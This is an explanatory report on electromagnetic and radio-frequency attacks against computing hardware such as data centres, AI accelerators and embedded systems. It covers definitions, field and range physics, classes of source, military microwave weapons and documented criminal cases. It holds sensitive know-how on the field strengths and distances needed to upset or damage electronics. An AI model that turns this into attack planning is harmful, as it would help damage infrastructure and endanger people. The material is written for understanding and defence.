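# High-power electromagnetic and radio-frequency attacks on computing hardware

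## What counts as an electromagnetic attack

Electromagnetic attacks on computing hardware use radio waves or electrical pulses to make electronics fail or to feed them false data. They work because every conductor in a computer is also, to some degree, an antenna. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) explains that the metal traces on a circuit board unintentionally pick up energy from their surroundings, and that the resulting voltages mix with the circuit's own. A strong enough field can burn out a chip, while a weaker one may crash a computer, flip a bit in its memory or change a sensor's readings.

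The targets considered here run AI and vary widely in size. An AI accelerator is a chip, often a graphics processor, that performs many of a neural network's multiplications at once. A data centre is a building full of networked computers, along with their power supply and cooling. An embedded system is a computer inside another machine, such as a car, a drone or a factory robot, where it reads sensors and drives motors.

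### Fields, frequencies and decibels

An electric field exerts a force on electric charges. The field strength at a point is measured in volts per metre (V/m). In a field of 100 V/m, two points a metre apart along the field differ by 100 volts, and two points a centimetre apart differ by one volt. Modern processors run on roughly one volt, but this is only a crude guide to scale because the voltage inside a device depends on coupling, the transfer of energy from the outside field into wires and circuits.

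A radio wave consists of an electric field and a magnetic field that oscillate together as the wave travels. The frequency *f* is the number of oscillations per second, in hertz (Hz), and the wavelength is the distance the wave travels during one oscillation, which equals the speed of light divided by *f*. The wavelength is 3 metres at 100 megahertz (MHz), 30 centimetres at 1 gigahertz (GHz) and 3 centimetres at 10 GHz. Microwaves are radio waves with frequencies between roughly 300 MHz and 300 GHz. A pulse's energy covers a range of frequencies, and the shorter the pulse, the wider the range. A pulse that lasts a billionth of a second contains frequencies up to about 1 GHz.

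Power density is the power that a wave carries through each square metre. Far from the source it follows from the field strength *E*:

S = E² / 377

The 377, in ohms, is the impedance of free space, a constant that fixes the ratio between the electric and magnetic parts of the wave. A field of 100 V/m therefore gives 10,000 / 377, or about 26.5 watts per square metre (W/m²). If 100 V/m is the peak of a steady sine wave, that is the power density at the peak, and the average over a cycle is half as much. Full sunlight delivers around 1,000 W/m² but doesn't crash computers, because its wavelength is far too short to drive currents along a cable. Assessing the danger therefore requires the frequency and peak field strength as well as the power density.

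Engineers compare field strengths in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. The difference in decibels between two fields is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their field strengths, which equals 10 times the logarithm of the ratio of their power densities. A metal enclosure with 20 dB of shielding cuts the field strength tenfold and the power density a hundredfold. Shielding of 40 dB cuts the field strength a hundredfold, and 60 dB cuts it a thousandfold.

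High-power electromagnetics (HPEM) is the study of fields strong enough to disturb or damage electronics. The usual threshold is a peak field of 100 V/m, set in IEC (2005) by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes world standards for electrical equipment. The commission chose this figure to be well above the conditions that ordinary product tests cover. The European immunity standard for multimedia and IT equipment, which a test laboratory summarises in IB-Lenhardt's *EN 55035 (CISPR 35)*, requires immunity to only 3 V/m between 80 MHz and 1 GHz. (Immunity is the level of disturbance that equipment withstands while it works as specified.) By the formula above, 3 V/m is 0.024 W/m², so the HPEM threshold is about 33 times higher in field strength and 1,100 times higher in power density, a difference of 30 dB.

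More than one standard uses a level as low as 3 V/m. Radasky, an engineer who chaired the IEC's subcommittee on high-power transients, notes that commercial requirements above 10 V/m are rare because standards writers judge the extra protection too expensive for homes and factories. The common test method, IEC (2020), assumes that the transmitter is not close to the equipment. A draft successor to the multimedia standard, CENELEC's *Electromagnetic compatibility of multimedia equipment* (2025), widens the frequency range of the radiated test but still excludes some extreme environments from its scope.

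Vehicle electronics face stricter tests than servers. Interference Technology's *AR EMC Immunity Testing Standards Overview* (2022) gives suggested levels of 25 to 100 V/m for cars and their components, and up to 7,200 V/m for pulsed signals for commercial aircraft equipment. A car's computer may therefore have been shown to work in fields that nobody has ever applied to a server. But a server that passed at 3 V/m may keep working at many times that level, and only a test to failure can show where it stops.

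### The 1999 definition

Whether electromagnetic interference counts as an attack depends on intent, which field strength does not reveal. The standard definition of intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI) includes intent and comes from a resolution that the International Union of Radio Science (URSI, from its French initials) passed in Toronto in August 1999. URSI (1999) describes IEMI as the "intentional malicious generation of electromagnetic energy" that puts "noise or signals" into electrical equipment and so disrupts, confuses or damages it, where the aim is terrorism or crime.

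The resolution called this "criminal activities using electromagnetic tools". In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference (IEMI) and Its Impact on the U.S. Power Grid*, Radasky and Savage (2010) trace the wording to a workshop in Zurich six months earlier and report that specialists came to prefer "IEMI" to "EM terrorism" because "IEMI" is more general. The IEC adopted the sentence unchanged in its 2005 standard.

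The words "intentional" and "malicious" in the definition exclude accidents, which can be just as harmful. Radasky and Savage recount that when antilock brakes first came to Germany, some cars had brake trouble as they passed a radio transmitter beside the autobahn, until engineers put up a mesh screen. "Noise or signals" covers both attacks that swamp a circuit and attacks that feed it false signals. The resolution also refers to offending "currents or radiation", so energy that arrives along a wire counts as well. The definition sets no minimum power for an attack.

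The weakest part of the 1999 definition is its clause on purpose, which covers only terrorist and criminal attacks. Radasky and Savage point out that it doesn't mention hackers, although an attack for amusement is a crime in most countries anyway. It also leaves out military attacks. An army that brings down an enemy drone with microwaves in wartime is neither terrorist nor criminal, so its attack doesn't count as IEMI, even though the drone's electronics are exposed to the same field as in a criminal attack. *HPEM*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, adds military purposes to the list, which makes its definition more useful to anyone who has to protect equipment.

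Radasky and Savage list the HPEM environments as nearby lightning, static discharge, switching in electrical substations, radar, the nuclear pulse and IEMI. The first few are natural or accidental, while IEMI is deliberate and local. IEEE's *Iemi* adds that the source is typically portable or vehicle-borne and within metres or tens of metres of its target. *SoK* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 80 papers on attacks and defences and uses the term IEMI for all of them, including attacks with less than 10 watts of transmitter power, some of which need not produce 100 V/m at the target. This use is legitimate because the 1999 wording sets no threshold, so the two terms overlap, with much but not all IEMI being high-power.

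The history explains the double usage. Baum (2007) recalls in *Reminiscences of High-Power Electromagnetics* that serious attention to the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons began in the early 1960s, the era of high-altitude tests. Researchers later extended the work to conventional sources and antennas. URSI passed a resolution on the nuclear pulse in 1984. In the late 1990s concern turned to civilian targets. IEEE's *Em Terrorism* attributes this shift to advances in solid-state sources, which let people outside government produce disruptive fields. Computer security researchers then began using much weaker equipment to produce more specific effects. Jiang and colleagues date the practical start of this work to 2002, when Quisquater and Samyde showed that a field could induce errors in a processor. They also highlight 2013 work by Kune and colleagues, who used under 10 watts to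 feed false signals to cardiac implants and microphones. The number of published attacks of this kind has since grown almost exponentially.

### What each kind does to its target

High-power microwaves (HPM) reach the target as an intense beam or burst around one frequency. The IEC classifies a signal as narrowband if its bandwidth is below 1% of its centre frequency. Radasky observes that, with so much power in so narrow a band, failures in testing are often permanent damage, a physical change in a component that requires repair or replacement. An older definition limited HPM to sources with peak power above 100 megawatts. The IEC keeps that figure as a historical note, since the effect on equipment depends on the field that reaches it rather than the transmitter's rated power.

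An ultra-wideband pulse spreads its energy from perhaps tens of megahertz to several gigahertz. Little of the energy falls at any one frequency, so damage is less likely than with HPM. The pulse is more likely to cause upset, a malfunction such as corrupted data or a crash that leaves the hardware intact. Sources can repeat the pulse many times, which raises the chance that one arrives when the electronics are vulnerable.

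Radiated energy weakens as it crosses open space. An attacker can avoid this loss by injecting energy into a cable. A generator connected to a power or data line sends its output along the line to the equipment at the other end, where it can cause upset or damage. The IEC calls a conducted environment high-power when voltages typically exceed 1,000 volts.

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) comes from a nuclear explosion more than about 30 kilometres up and has three parts, named E1, E2 and E3. It can upset or damage electronics directly, and can also disrupt the power grid they depend on. Its reach sets it apart from other electromagnetic attacks. The IEC describes the field as relatively uniform over distances of 1,000 kilometres, so moving a computer across a car park makes no difference, though it helps considerably against an antenna in a van. Newspapers often use "EMP" for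 both kinds of attack, which Radasky and Savage regret.

Radio jamming does not damage the target's circuits. The jammer transmits noise on the receiver's channel, which masks the wanted signal, and reception returns when the noise stops. The energy enters through the antenna, which is designed to receive radio waves, whereas nearly all the other attacks in this list use a path that the designer never intended.

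Electromagnetic fault injection uses a nearby field to cause errors in a chip's computation. Jiang and colleagues describe two main uses. One is to make an encryption circuit produce faulty results from which an attacker can work out the secret key. The other is to make a processor skip or execute instructions that guard privileged functions. Electromagnetic signal injection corrupts the data before the computation starts. A field adds a false signal to a sensor or cable, and the chip processes it correctly as if it were real data. Jiang and colleagues stress that the manipulated values can stay within a seemingly normal range, which makes this attack hard to notice and especially relevant to robots and vehicles.

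In eavesdropping, the signal travels from the target to the attacker. Electronics radiate faint traces of what they process, and an attacker with a receiver may reconstruct a screen image or a key. Measures that stop such leaks are known as TEMPEST. A listener who only receives generates no energy, so eavesdropping alone is not IEMI, even when its purpose is criminal. Leakage is usually said to threaten the confidentiality of data, and injection its integrity. *Injected and leaked* (Yan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) blurs this division by using an injected field to amplify leakage that would otherwise have been too weak to exploit. Such an attacker does generate energy maliciously, but wants the target to keep working undisturbed. The 1999 definition, which refers to disrupting, confusing and damaging systems, was not written with this case in mind.

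### Hard cases

The field near a lightning strike is high-power and can destroy a server, but lightning is not intentional, so it counts as high-power electromagnetics (HPEM) but not as intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI).

IEEE's *HPEM* lists extreme geomagnetic storms as one of three categories of HPEM threat, alongside HEMP and IEMI, although no storm comes near the threshold of 100 V/m that the same overview repeats. A severe storm induces an electric field at the ground of some volts per kilometre, or thousandths of a volt per metre. The field does harm because a transmission line adds it up over hundreds of kilometres and passes the resulting current through transformers. It would not affect a laptop that isn't connected to the grid. Storms are grouped with other HPEM threats because their effect resembles E3, the slow part of the nuclear pulse, and because the same people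 study both.

Suppose a burglar uses a phone jammer to stop a shop's alarm from calling for help over the mobile network. This meets the 1999 definition of IEMI because the burglar deliberately generates noise that disrupts an electronic system for a criminal purpose, even if the field stays well under 100 V/m. Some engineers would prefer to classify jamming separately because it requires a different defence. A shield around the alarm would protect it from a microwave source, but would also block the network signal it needs. The remedy for jamming is a second channel, such as a wired connection. This difference matters more than the label because it affects what the shop needs to spend money on.

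The same reasoning applies to a jammer that blocks a time signal. Many networks and data centres set their clocks by navigation satellites, whose signals are extremely faint at ground level. Radasky counts the jamming of satellite navigation around Seoul in March 2011 among the documented cases of IEMI, and the definition supports including it. Unusually, the trouble may surface hours later, in machines that the jammer's field never touched, because local clocks keep running without the reference and slowly drift. If the attacker transmits a counterfeit time instead, the result resembles signal injection, except that the false signal enters through the intended antenna in the expected format.

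The last case is a small device that plugs into a USB port and sends a surge into the computer. This is still IEMI, even though the surge doesn't travel through the air and its voltage may be lower than the kilovolt that the IEC gives as typical of conducted HPEM. URSI's text includes currents, Radasky and Savage treat conducted and radiated delivery as the two main routes, and Jiang and colleagues include attacks over a physical connection. For the defender, though, the device is more like a hammer than a microwave beam, because the attacker must reach the machine and a locked door stops the attack. Electromagnetic fields, by contrast, pass through fences and walls, which is partly why URSI drew up its resolution.

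### Why it is not a cyberattack

A cyberattack reaches its target through software or a network, and the attacker needs a flaw in a program, a stolen password or a careless user. Intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI) requires none of these because the energy couples into the wiring whatever code is running. Patches and firewalls therefore don't stop it, and a computer with perfect software and no network connection is as exposed as any other.

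The effects of an electromagnetic attack can look like those of a network or software attack. A server may stop responding because of a flood of network traffic or a burst of electromagnetic pulses. A processor that skips a password check because of an injected fault ends up in the same state as one with a bug in the check. An attacker can also combine the two kinds of attack, for example by extracting a key through fault injection and then using it to log in over the network.

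Electromagnetic attacks and network intrusions leave different evidence. An intruder may trip alarms on the way through a firewall, but according to IEEE's *Fear of Frying* (2014), someone with an electromagnetic weapon can try repeatedly without anyone noticing until computers begin to fail, and even then the owners may not know the cause. Logs record the crash or the corrupted file, but both have many innocent explanations. Radasky therefore recommends detectors that monitor the field near sensitive equipment, partly to give investigators a record of the attack. Without one, they will naturally look for a bug or a faulty part.

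## Sources, their reach and their recorded use

The strength of the field at a target depends on the source's power, how tightly its antenna concentrates that power, and the distance from source to target. This is why strong sources tend to be large and why someone with a small one has to get close.

### Field strength and distance

Suppose that an antenna radiates a power *P* equally in all directions. At a distance *r* the power has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*r*². Real antennas favour one direction, and the gain *G* is the factor by which an antenna raises the power density there. The power density in the beam is therefore *PG* / 4π*r*². It also equals *E*² / 377, and since 377 / 4π is almost exactly 30, the field strength is

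E = √(30·P·G) / r

with *P* in watts and *r* in metres. The product *P·G* is the effective radiated power. A 10-megawatt transmitter with an antenna gain of 100 has an effective radiated power of 1 gigawatt (GW), a billion watts. The square root of 30 billion is about 173,000, so the field is about 1,700 V/m at 100 metres and 170 V/m at 1 kilometre. These are effective (root-mean-square) values, and the crests of the wave are 1.4 times higher, at about 2,400 and 240 V/m. The beam therefore stays above the HPEM threshold, a peak of 100 V/m, out to some 2.4 kilometres.

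Field strength is inversely proportional to distance, and power density to the square of distance, so an attacker ten times as far away needs a hundred times the effective radiated power to produce the same field. Moving a building's fence from 10 metres to 100 metres away therefore cuts the field from a source at the fence tenfold, as much as 20 dB of shielding would.

The formula assumes a clear line of sight. Reflections from the ground can raise or lower the result, and a wall with 20 dB of shielding would reduce the 1,700 V/m in the example to 170 V/m. The formula gives too high a figure very close to a large antenna, where the beam has not yet formed.

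The gain of a fixed-size antenna rises with the square of the frequency, but powerful sources are harder to build at high frequencies. Mora, Vega and colleagues (2014) report in *Study and Classification of Potential IEMI Sources* that the peak power of many microwave sources falls approximately with the square of the frequency. These effects roughly cancel, so raising the frequency does little to extend the reach, and the choice of frequency matters mainly for how well the energy gets into the target.

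Engineers often rate a pulse source by multiplying its peak field by the distance at which they measured it. The product, in volts, is the same at any distance in the open. Dividing it by a distance gives the peak field there, so a source rated at 100,000 volts produces 10,000 V/m at 10 metres and 100 V/m at 1 kilometre. Mora and colleagues found this rating for 35 published sources, and about 83% were between 10,000 and 1 million volts.

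Radasky and Savage advise planners to expect peak fields of around 10,000 V/m outside a building. Producing that field at 100 metres takes a source rated at 1 million volts, and only three of the 35 sources exceeded that rating. A field that strong would therefore come from either one of the strongest sources known or an ordinary one a few car lengths from the wall.

### High peaks, little energy

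Power is energy divided by time, so a source can produce very high power from a small amount of energy if it releases it quickly enough. A 10 GW pulse lasting 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) contains 1 kilojoule, the energy a one-kilowatt electric heater uses in a second. Mora and colleagues note that specialists in the late 1990s took these two figures to be about the limit for a single microwave source.

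Still shorter pulses push the peak higher. JOLT, a test system that the US Air Force Research Laboratory built between 1997 and 1999, has the highest rating in the survey, 5.3 million volts, which corresponds to 53,000 V/m at 100 metres. But each pulse lasts only about a tenth of a nanosecond. By the formula for power density, it delivers less than a thousandth of a joule to a square metre at that distance, as much as sunlight delivers in under a microsecond. The 1 GW beam in the earlier example, switched on for 100 nanoseconds, would deliver nearly the same energy as a JOLT pulse with less than a twentieth of the peak field. Melting a wire depends on the energy delivered, but a high peak field may be enough to flip a bit or start a spark.

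Air limits how much power an antenna of a given size can radiate. At about 3 million V/m, free electrons in air at sea level gain enough speed between collisions to knock more electrons out of the molecules they hit. These electrons do the same, and the avalanche leaves a channel of conducting gas that short-circuits the field. Very short pulses end before the avalanche has fully grown, so air withstands a 10-nanosecond pulse at 2.3 times the steady limit. A field of 3 million V/m corresponds to roughly 24 GW per square metre. Beyond that, more power requires a wider antenna, which is one reason the strongest sources are too large to fit in a suitcase.

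### Classes of source

Nuclear explosions and the low-power laboratory equipment that researchers aim at single chips and sensors are separate cases. Giri and Tesche (2004), in *Classification of intentional electromagnetic environments (IEME)*, proposed sorting the other sources by frequency coverage, technological sophistication and effect on the target. The IEC standard of 2005 incorporated their frequency-coverage classes.

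These classes are based on the band ratio, which is the highest frequency divided by the lowest in the narrowest range that contains 90% of the pulse's energy. A pure tone has a ratio of 1. *An Overview of High-Power Electromagnetic (HPEM) Radiating and Conducting Systems* (Giri, Tesche and Baum, 2006) describes test systems for the upper classes. The table combines its figures with those of Mora and colleagues, and uses the worked example for the narrowest class. The fields at 100 metres are calculated peaks in the open.

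| Class | Band ratio | Example | Peak field × distance | Peak field at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoband (narrowband, including HPM) | below 1.01 | 1 GW beam, as above | 245,000 V | 2,400 V/m |
| Mesoband | 1.01 to 3 | MATRIX | 90,000 V | 900 V/m |
| Sub-hyperband | 3 to 10 | THOR | 680,000 V | 6,800 V/m |
| Hyperband | above 10 | JOLT | 5,300,000 V | 53,000 V/m |

A mesoband source produces an oscillation that dies away after some cycles, like a struck bell. Most people mean the two widest classes when they refer to ultra-wideband pulses. The last column does not rank the classes by danger, because each computer responds most strongly at certain frequencies. Radasky and Savage explain that a narrowband source matched to one of those frequencies puts far more of its energy to use than a hyperband pulse does. But because the attacker rarely knows the right frequency, Radasky and Savage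 expect hyperband pulses to cause upset more consistently.

Mora and colleagues classify portability using four sizes from the International Telecommunication Union: pocket, briefcase, motor vehicle and trailer. They collected 55 sources that radiate energy and 21 that inject it into a cable. Most of the radiating sources needed a vehicle or a trailer, 18% fitted in a briefcase and none fitted in a pocket. Nearly all the cable injectors fitted in a briefcase, and 81% fell in a price class of €1,000 to €100,000. Only 24% of the radiating sources were that cheap, and most cost more.

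Even a briefcase-sized source can produce a strong field at a distance. One from a German company reportedly produces 225,000 V/m at 1 metre. If the field is inversely proportional to distance, it is still about 10,000 V/m at 22 metres. The source is therefore a serious threat from the other side of a wall or a narrow street, but a weak one from the far end of a car park.

The survey by Mora and colleagues excludes some of the strongest equipment, high-power microwave sources that need heavy power supplies and cooling, because it would be hard to bring to a target. The survey also draws mostly on scientific papers and standards, which cover laboratory instruments more often than improvised devices. Its proportions therefore describe what engineers have published, which may differ a good deal from what criminals own.

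Giri and Tesche grade the skill needed to build a source as low, medium or high. A low-tech source performs poorly but is easy to assemble and to hide in a truck. A medium-grade source requires a qualified electrical engineer and better components. Specialists may tailor a high-grade source to a particular target. Mora and colleagues found price easier to measure than skill. The published schemes for grading skill were hard to apply because few of them explain where one grade ends and the next begins.

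Giri also linked effects to rough field strengths: about 1 V/m for harmless noise, 10 V/m for false information, 100 V/m for temporary upset and 1,000 V/m for permanent damage. On that scale, the 1 GW beam could cause damage at 100 metres and upset at 1 kilometre. But the levels are spaced by factors of ten, and individual machines differ widely from them.

### Military weapons and their tests

Armies have the money and vehicles for large sources, and several now test or buy microwave weapons. Most of the public evidence on these weapons comes from the companies that sell them. These companies tend to quote ranges and numbers of drones rather than field strengths, so outsiders can't check the claims against the range formula.

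The best-known test against computers in a building took place in Utah on 16 October 2012. Under a programme called CHAMP, a B-52 bomber released a cruise missile carrying a microwave emitter instead of a warhead. Breaking Defense's *New Air Force Missile Turns Out Lights With Raytheon Microwave Tech* (2012) reports that a television camera in an unoccupied target building showed rows of desktop computers running programs. The computers went dark as the missile passed overhead, and the camera went dark a moment later. A Boeing spokesman quoted in the article said the missile hit seven target buildings.

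Staff from the customer, the Air Force Research Laboratory, watched the CHAMP demonstration alongside the contractors, but the public account comes from the contractor. Boeing (2012) announced that the missile had knocked out the target's "data and electronic subsystems", under a headline about degrading or destroying electronics. The statement omits the field strength, the distance, any description of the walls, and whether the computers would have worked again after a restart. The last omission matters most to anyone protecting a data centre, because an outage of minutes is very different from the loss of the hardware. CHAMP therefore establishes that a microwave source in the air can stop ordinary computers indoors, but not what field strength that requires.

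Since then, small drones have become the main target. Leonidas, a microwave system from the American company Epirus, is among the most thoroughly documented. Epirus (2026) says it disabled 49 drones at once in a live-fire demonstration in 2025. The company also markets it against drones controlled through an optical fibre. A jammer cannot stop these drones because they have no radio link, so if Leonidas brings one down, energy must have entered its electronics by some other route.

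Purchases give some support to the company's claims. The Vanguard USA's *Epirus* reports that the US Army has awarded more than $120 million for Leonidas since 2023, and that an $18 million contract, which the company's chief executive described in October 2026, is for mobile versions. The smaller mobile version has about a third of the larger one's power and a third of its range. By the formula, cutting the power to a third would reduce the range only to 58%, so the antenna gain must also be lower, as expected with a smaller antenna.

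In the same month, the US Department of War chose Leonidas and three laser weapons for a domestic trial. *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026) describes them as the first to be fielded and tested there under the programme. Brigadier General Matt Ross, the officer in charge, said in the announcement, which appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, that there is "no silver bullet" against drones. The trial is meant to gather data on performance, costs and requirements, which suggests that the department doesn't consider the demonstrations conclusive. *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (Scoles, 2026) is similarly cautious, saying that such weapons may offer a cheaper answer to drones "after decades of hype".

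The main public claim about Britain's RapidDestroyer comes from a government rather than a company. In April 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced that soldiers had used the weapon to bring down two swarms of drones in a trial in Wales, and gave its range as up to 1 kilometre. The ministry is not a disinterested source, because it also paid for the development, but the fact that soldiers operated the weapon lends the claim some support.

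Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms company, claims an effective range of more than 3 kilometres against small drones for its truck-mounted Hurricane 3000. TechRadar's *China wants to counter drone swarms using high power microwave weapons* compares this with a reported range of about 2 kilometres for Leonidas. Producing the same field at 3 kilometres as at 2 requires 2.25 times the effective radiated power, which is quite possible. But the comparison is of little use unless both figures refer to the same type of drone and the same effect, and neither company has published enough to tell.

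A July 2026 survey from China's National University of Defence Technology made headlines with a figure of 100 GW, which *Up to 100 gigawatts* (Chen, 2026) reports as the output of the country's microwave weapons. However, the survey covers pulsed-power drivers, the electrical supplies that feed a microwave source, so the 100 GW may be the input power. Mora and colleagues report that one type of high-power microwave tube converts only 1 to 15% of its input into microwaves. At that efficiency, a 100 GW driver would yield 1 to 15 GW, close to the older estimate of the limit for a single source. The 100 GW figure may well be accurate without representing a tenfold advance in weapons.

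In the most recent test, in November 2026, the Turkish defence company Aselsan launched 51 drones at once to mark its 51st anniversary and, by its own account, disabled all of them within seconds with its Ejderha system. Daily Sabah's *Turkish firm's system neutralizes 51 drones within seconds* repeats the company's statement, in which Aselsan also says that Ejderha has entered mass production but gives no distance for the swarm. In an earlier, more informative stage of the test, Ejderha stopped two tethered drones from about 1,000 metres. If the tether was optical fibre, jamming cannot explain the result, just as with Leonidas. If it was a metal cable, it may have collected some of the energy.

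### From drones to computers indoors

Successful attacks on drones show that a vehicle can carry a source strong enough to upset working electronics hundreds of metres away, and that one beam can cover many targets at once. Robots, cars and aircraft that work outdoors are exposed in much the same way.

Radasky and Savage point out that most experiments expose the equipment directly to the antenna, whereas a building or a windowless room reduces the field. If a weapon can stop a drone at 1 kilometre, it would have to come within 100 metres to produce the same field at the same electronics behind a wall with 20 dB of shielding. With 40 dB, it would have to come within 10 metres. Many ordinary walls give less than 20 dB, especially where there are windows, so a building may not be enough to protect the computers inside it.

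An upset also has different consequences for a drone than for a server. Aselsan says that Ejderha can suppress, restart, neutralise or damage its targets. A drone whose flight computer restarts in mid-air will probably crash and be damaged by the impact, while a server that restarts is usually running again within minutes. A count of fallen drones therefore includes both those whose electronics were upset and those whose electronics were damaged, but only damage would force the owner of a data centre to replace hardware.

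Still, a data centre has weaknesses that a drone lacks and that drone tests therefore don't measure. It is large, it cannot move, and long power and data cables enter it from outside.

### Recorded crimes

Frank Sabath, an engineer at a research institute of the German armed forces, collected the criminal cases reported in the open literature. His short paper, *Threat of Electromagnetic Terrorism*, gives a count of eight cases but lists seven. The missing case appears in his fuller presentation, *Analysis of documented IEMI attacks and Classification of IEMI caused effects* (2012). In that case, somebody tried to blackmail a bank in the City of London by threatening to use electromagnetic devices against its computers. Sabath records no attack on the bank, so seven is the better count of attacks.

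The case closest to the subject of AI and data centres happened in the Netherlands, where a man disrupted a local bank's computer network because the bank had refused him a loan. Sabath describes the device as the size of a briefcase and says the man learned how to build it from the internet. He rates the skill involved as amateur, and lists the effects as malfunction or destruction of components, with degradation or loss of the network's main function. He doesn't give the date, the field strength or the length of the outage. The case is still a reason not to read too much into thescarcity of small, cheap radiating devices in the survey of published sources, because an attacker who can get within a few metres doesn't need a good device.

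In Japan, criminals used a device on a gaming machine to trigger a false win. A thief in St Petersburg disabled the security system of a jeweller's shop. Chechen rebels defeated another security system in Russia to enter a controlled area. They also jammed police radios during a raid in Kizlyar, Dagestan. Car thieves in Berlin and other European cities used mobile-phone jammers against the security systems of limousines.

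In the attack that caused the widest disruption, somebody injected a voltage into a telephone line in Moscow and stopped an automatic exchange, which left 200,000 people without a telephone for a day. Sabath lists the motive as unknown.

Only three or four of the seven attacks involved a device that radiates a disruptive field into electronics. Two others were jamming, and one was injection into a cable. The doubtful case is the attack in which Chechen rebels defeated a security system to enter a controlled area, because Sabath calls the device a disruptor in one place and gives the technology as unknown in another. None of the targets was a data centre.

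Sabath describes the attacks in his title as "documented", but he relied on earlier conference papers, and his account contains no measurements or court records. Radasky and Savage, who knew much of the same literature, wrote in January 2010 that "clear, convincing and documented evidence" of such attacks remained elusive. Both judgements can be right if Sabath meant that an account had been published and Radasky and Savage wanted proof. By the stricter standard, the record contains fewer than seven cases.

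Sabath's collection ends in 2012. Neither he nor Radasky and Savage record a confirmed attack on a data centre, but their work predates the current growth in AI facilities, and an attack could have happened since.

### Why the record is thin

One explanation is that victims don't recognise the attacks. Sabath argues that the target's operator sees a malfunction but cannot sense the field that caused it, while the attacker knows when the source was on but usually cannot see what it did. The field also leaves almost no trace once the source is off.

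An accident in California shows how this can go. In November 1999 San Diego Gas and Electric lost the use of a wireless network that controlled valves, and its staff could not open or close them remotely. Only later did investigators find that the cause was the radar of a ship 25 miles off the coast. Nobody was hiding anything, and the radar was a powerful and legal transmitter. A criminal who switched on a source for a few seconds and drove away would be much harder to find. (The distance is no guide to attacks on computers, because a wireless network has antennas meant to collect faint signals.)

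The cases that did reach Sabath also look like a biased sample. In each, investigators had a clue besides the electronic failure: the gaming machine paid out, the thieves took jewels or cars, or the rebels staged a raid. An attack that only crashed servers would offer no such clue.

The competing explanation is that attacks are rare because other methods are easier, and the same uncertainty also supports this one. An attacker who cannot see the result and doesn't know what field the target withstands may have to try repeatedly. A thief or a blackmailer wants something more dependable. The effect of cutting a cable is certain, and malicious software can send results back to the attacker. The offenders Sabath describes seem to have reasoned this way even when they chose electromagnetic tools. The car thieves used jammers that anybody could buy, and whoever stopped the Moscow exchange used a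 telephone line.

The absence of any known case of mass damage is fair evidence that attacks causing it have been very rare. Sabath's list of physical effects includes flashover between conductors and melted wires on chips and circuit boards, which an engineer can find under a microscope. A large computing company that lost hundreds of machines in one minute would surely examine some of them. It might keep the findings to itself, but it would be unlikely to mistake the event for ordinary wear. Brief upsets could easily go unrecognised, particularly in a single office or shop, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that they have been rare.

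The yearly risk therefore cannot be estimated. The seven cases come from several countries and are undated in Sabath's list, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate. Adjusting for unreported cases would require a guess, and the resulting figure would obscure that. Field detectors at a sample of banks and data centres would provide better evidence than another newspaper search because they would also register failed attacks.

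## Coupling: how the energy gets in

The field strengths given so far apply in the open. A chip responds only to the voltages on its own connections, and a wall, a cabinet, a metal case and a circuit board may lie between it and the open air. Savage, Gilbert and Radasky explain in *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (2010) that harm usually occurs when the field drives voltages and currents on a conductor and these then travel to a fragile component.

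### Front doors and back doors

Engineers call an entry path a front door if the designer built it to receive radio energy, and a back door if not. The satellite-navigation antenna on a data centre's roof, a robot's Wi-Fi antenna and a car's radar are all front doors. Dawson (2015), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Effects in Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that receivers have to be sensitive because radio signals arrive weak, and that a strong enough field can permanently damage the first stage behind the antenna. A filter can block other frequencies, but it can't block the receiver's own band without also blocking the wanted signal.

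Back doors include seams, ventilation holes, gaps around connectors, and cables. A camera is designed to receive light, so radio energy that gets into its data cable comes through a back door, even though the result is a false image. A wire that normally carries slow signals can still be vulnerable to high-frequency disturbances. Dawson describes how the non-linear parts of a circuit convert some of a high-frequency disturbance into a low-frequency one, which the circuit then passes on like any other signal.

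Cables can carry energy into the hardware in radiated attacks as well as conducted ones. According to EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, a field can act on the electronics directly or through the cables connected to them.

Radiated and conducted attacks work best at different frequencies. Radasky and Savage report that fields above 100 MHz readily enter poorly protected buildings and couple efficiently to the equipment inside. Disturbances below 10 MHz travel best along power and telephone cables that lead in from outside, because the wiring loses more energy at higher frequencies. Microwaves that strike a power line in the street will therefore mostly die out before they reach a server deep inside the building. If they instead come through a window and strike the last metre of cable behind the server, there is very little wire left to weaken them.

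### How a wire picks up a field

An electric field along a wire pushes the wire's charges towards one end, creating a current. If the field is at right angles to the wire, it pushes hardly any charge along it. A changing magnetic field drives a current around a closed loop, such as the one formed by a cable and the metal floor beneath it.

If the wire is much shorter than the wavelength, the field is nearly the same all along it. The voltage between its ends is then at most the field strength times the length. For a wire of 1 centimetre in a field of 50,000 V/m, the benchmark peak for E1, the fast first part of the nuclear pulse:

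V = 50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) uses this example and suggests that 500 V could be enough to destroy small components. But 500 V is an upper limit. The wire has to lie along the field, and a wire this short can supply so little current that almost any circuit connected to it will pull the voltage down. Savage and colleagues, whose report is the basis for much of Vermeer's analysis, consider a wristwatch much too small for the nuclear pulse to affect. The figure is more useful for comparing wires of different lengths. By the same arithmetic, a 10-centimetre wire could pick up 5,000 V.

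A longer wire can resonate. The charge that the field sets in motion travels along the wire at nearly the speed of light, reaches the end and turns back. If the field reverses at that moment, it pushes the returning charge along, and the current grows with each pass, like a swing pushed in time. The field reverses twice in each oscillation, so this happens when the trip along the wire takes half a period, which means that the wire is half a wavelength long:

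f = c / 2L

Here *c* is the speed of light and *L* is the length of the wire. A 1-metre wire resonates at about 150 MHz, and a 15-centimetre wire at about 1 GHz. A wire joined at one end to a large metal surface resonates at about half these frequencies, because its reflection in the metal acts as the other half of a wire twice as long. The resonant frequency of a real cable therefore depends on both its length and what it connects to.

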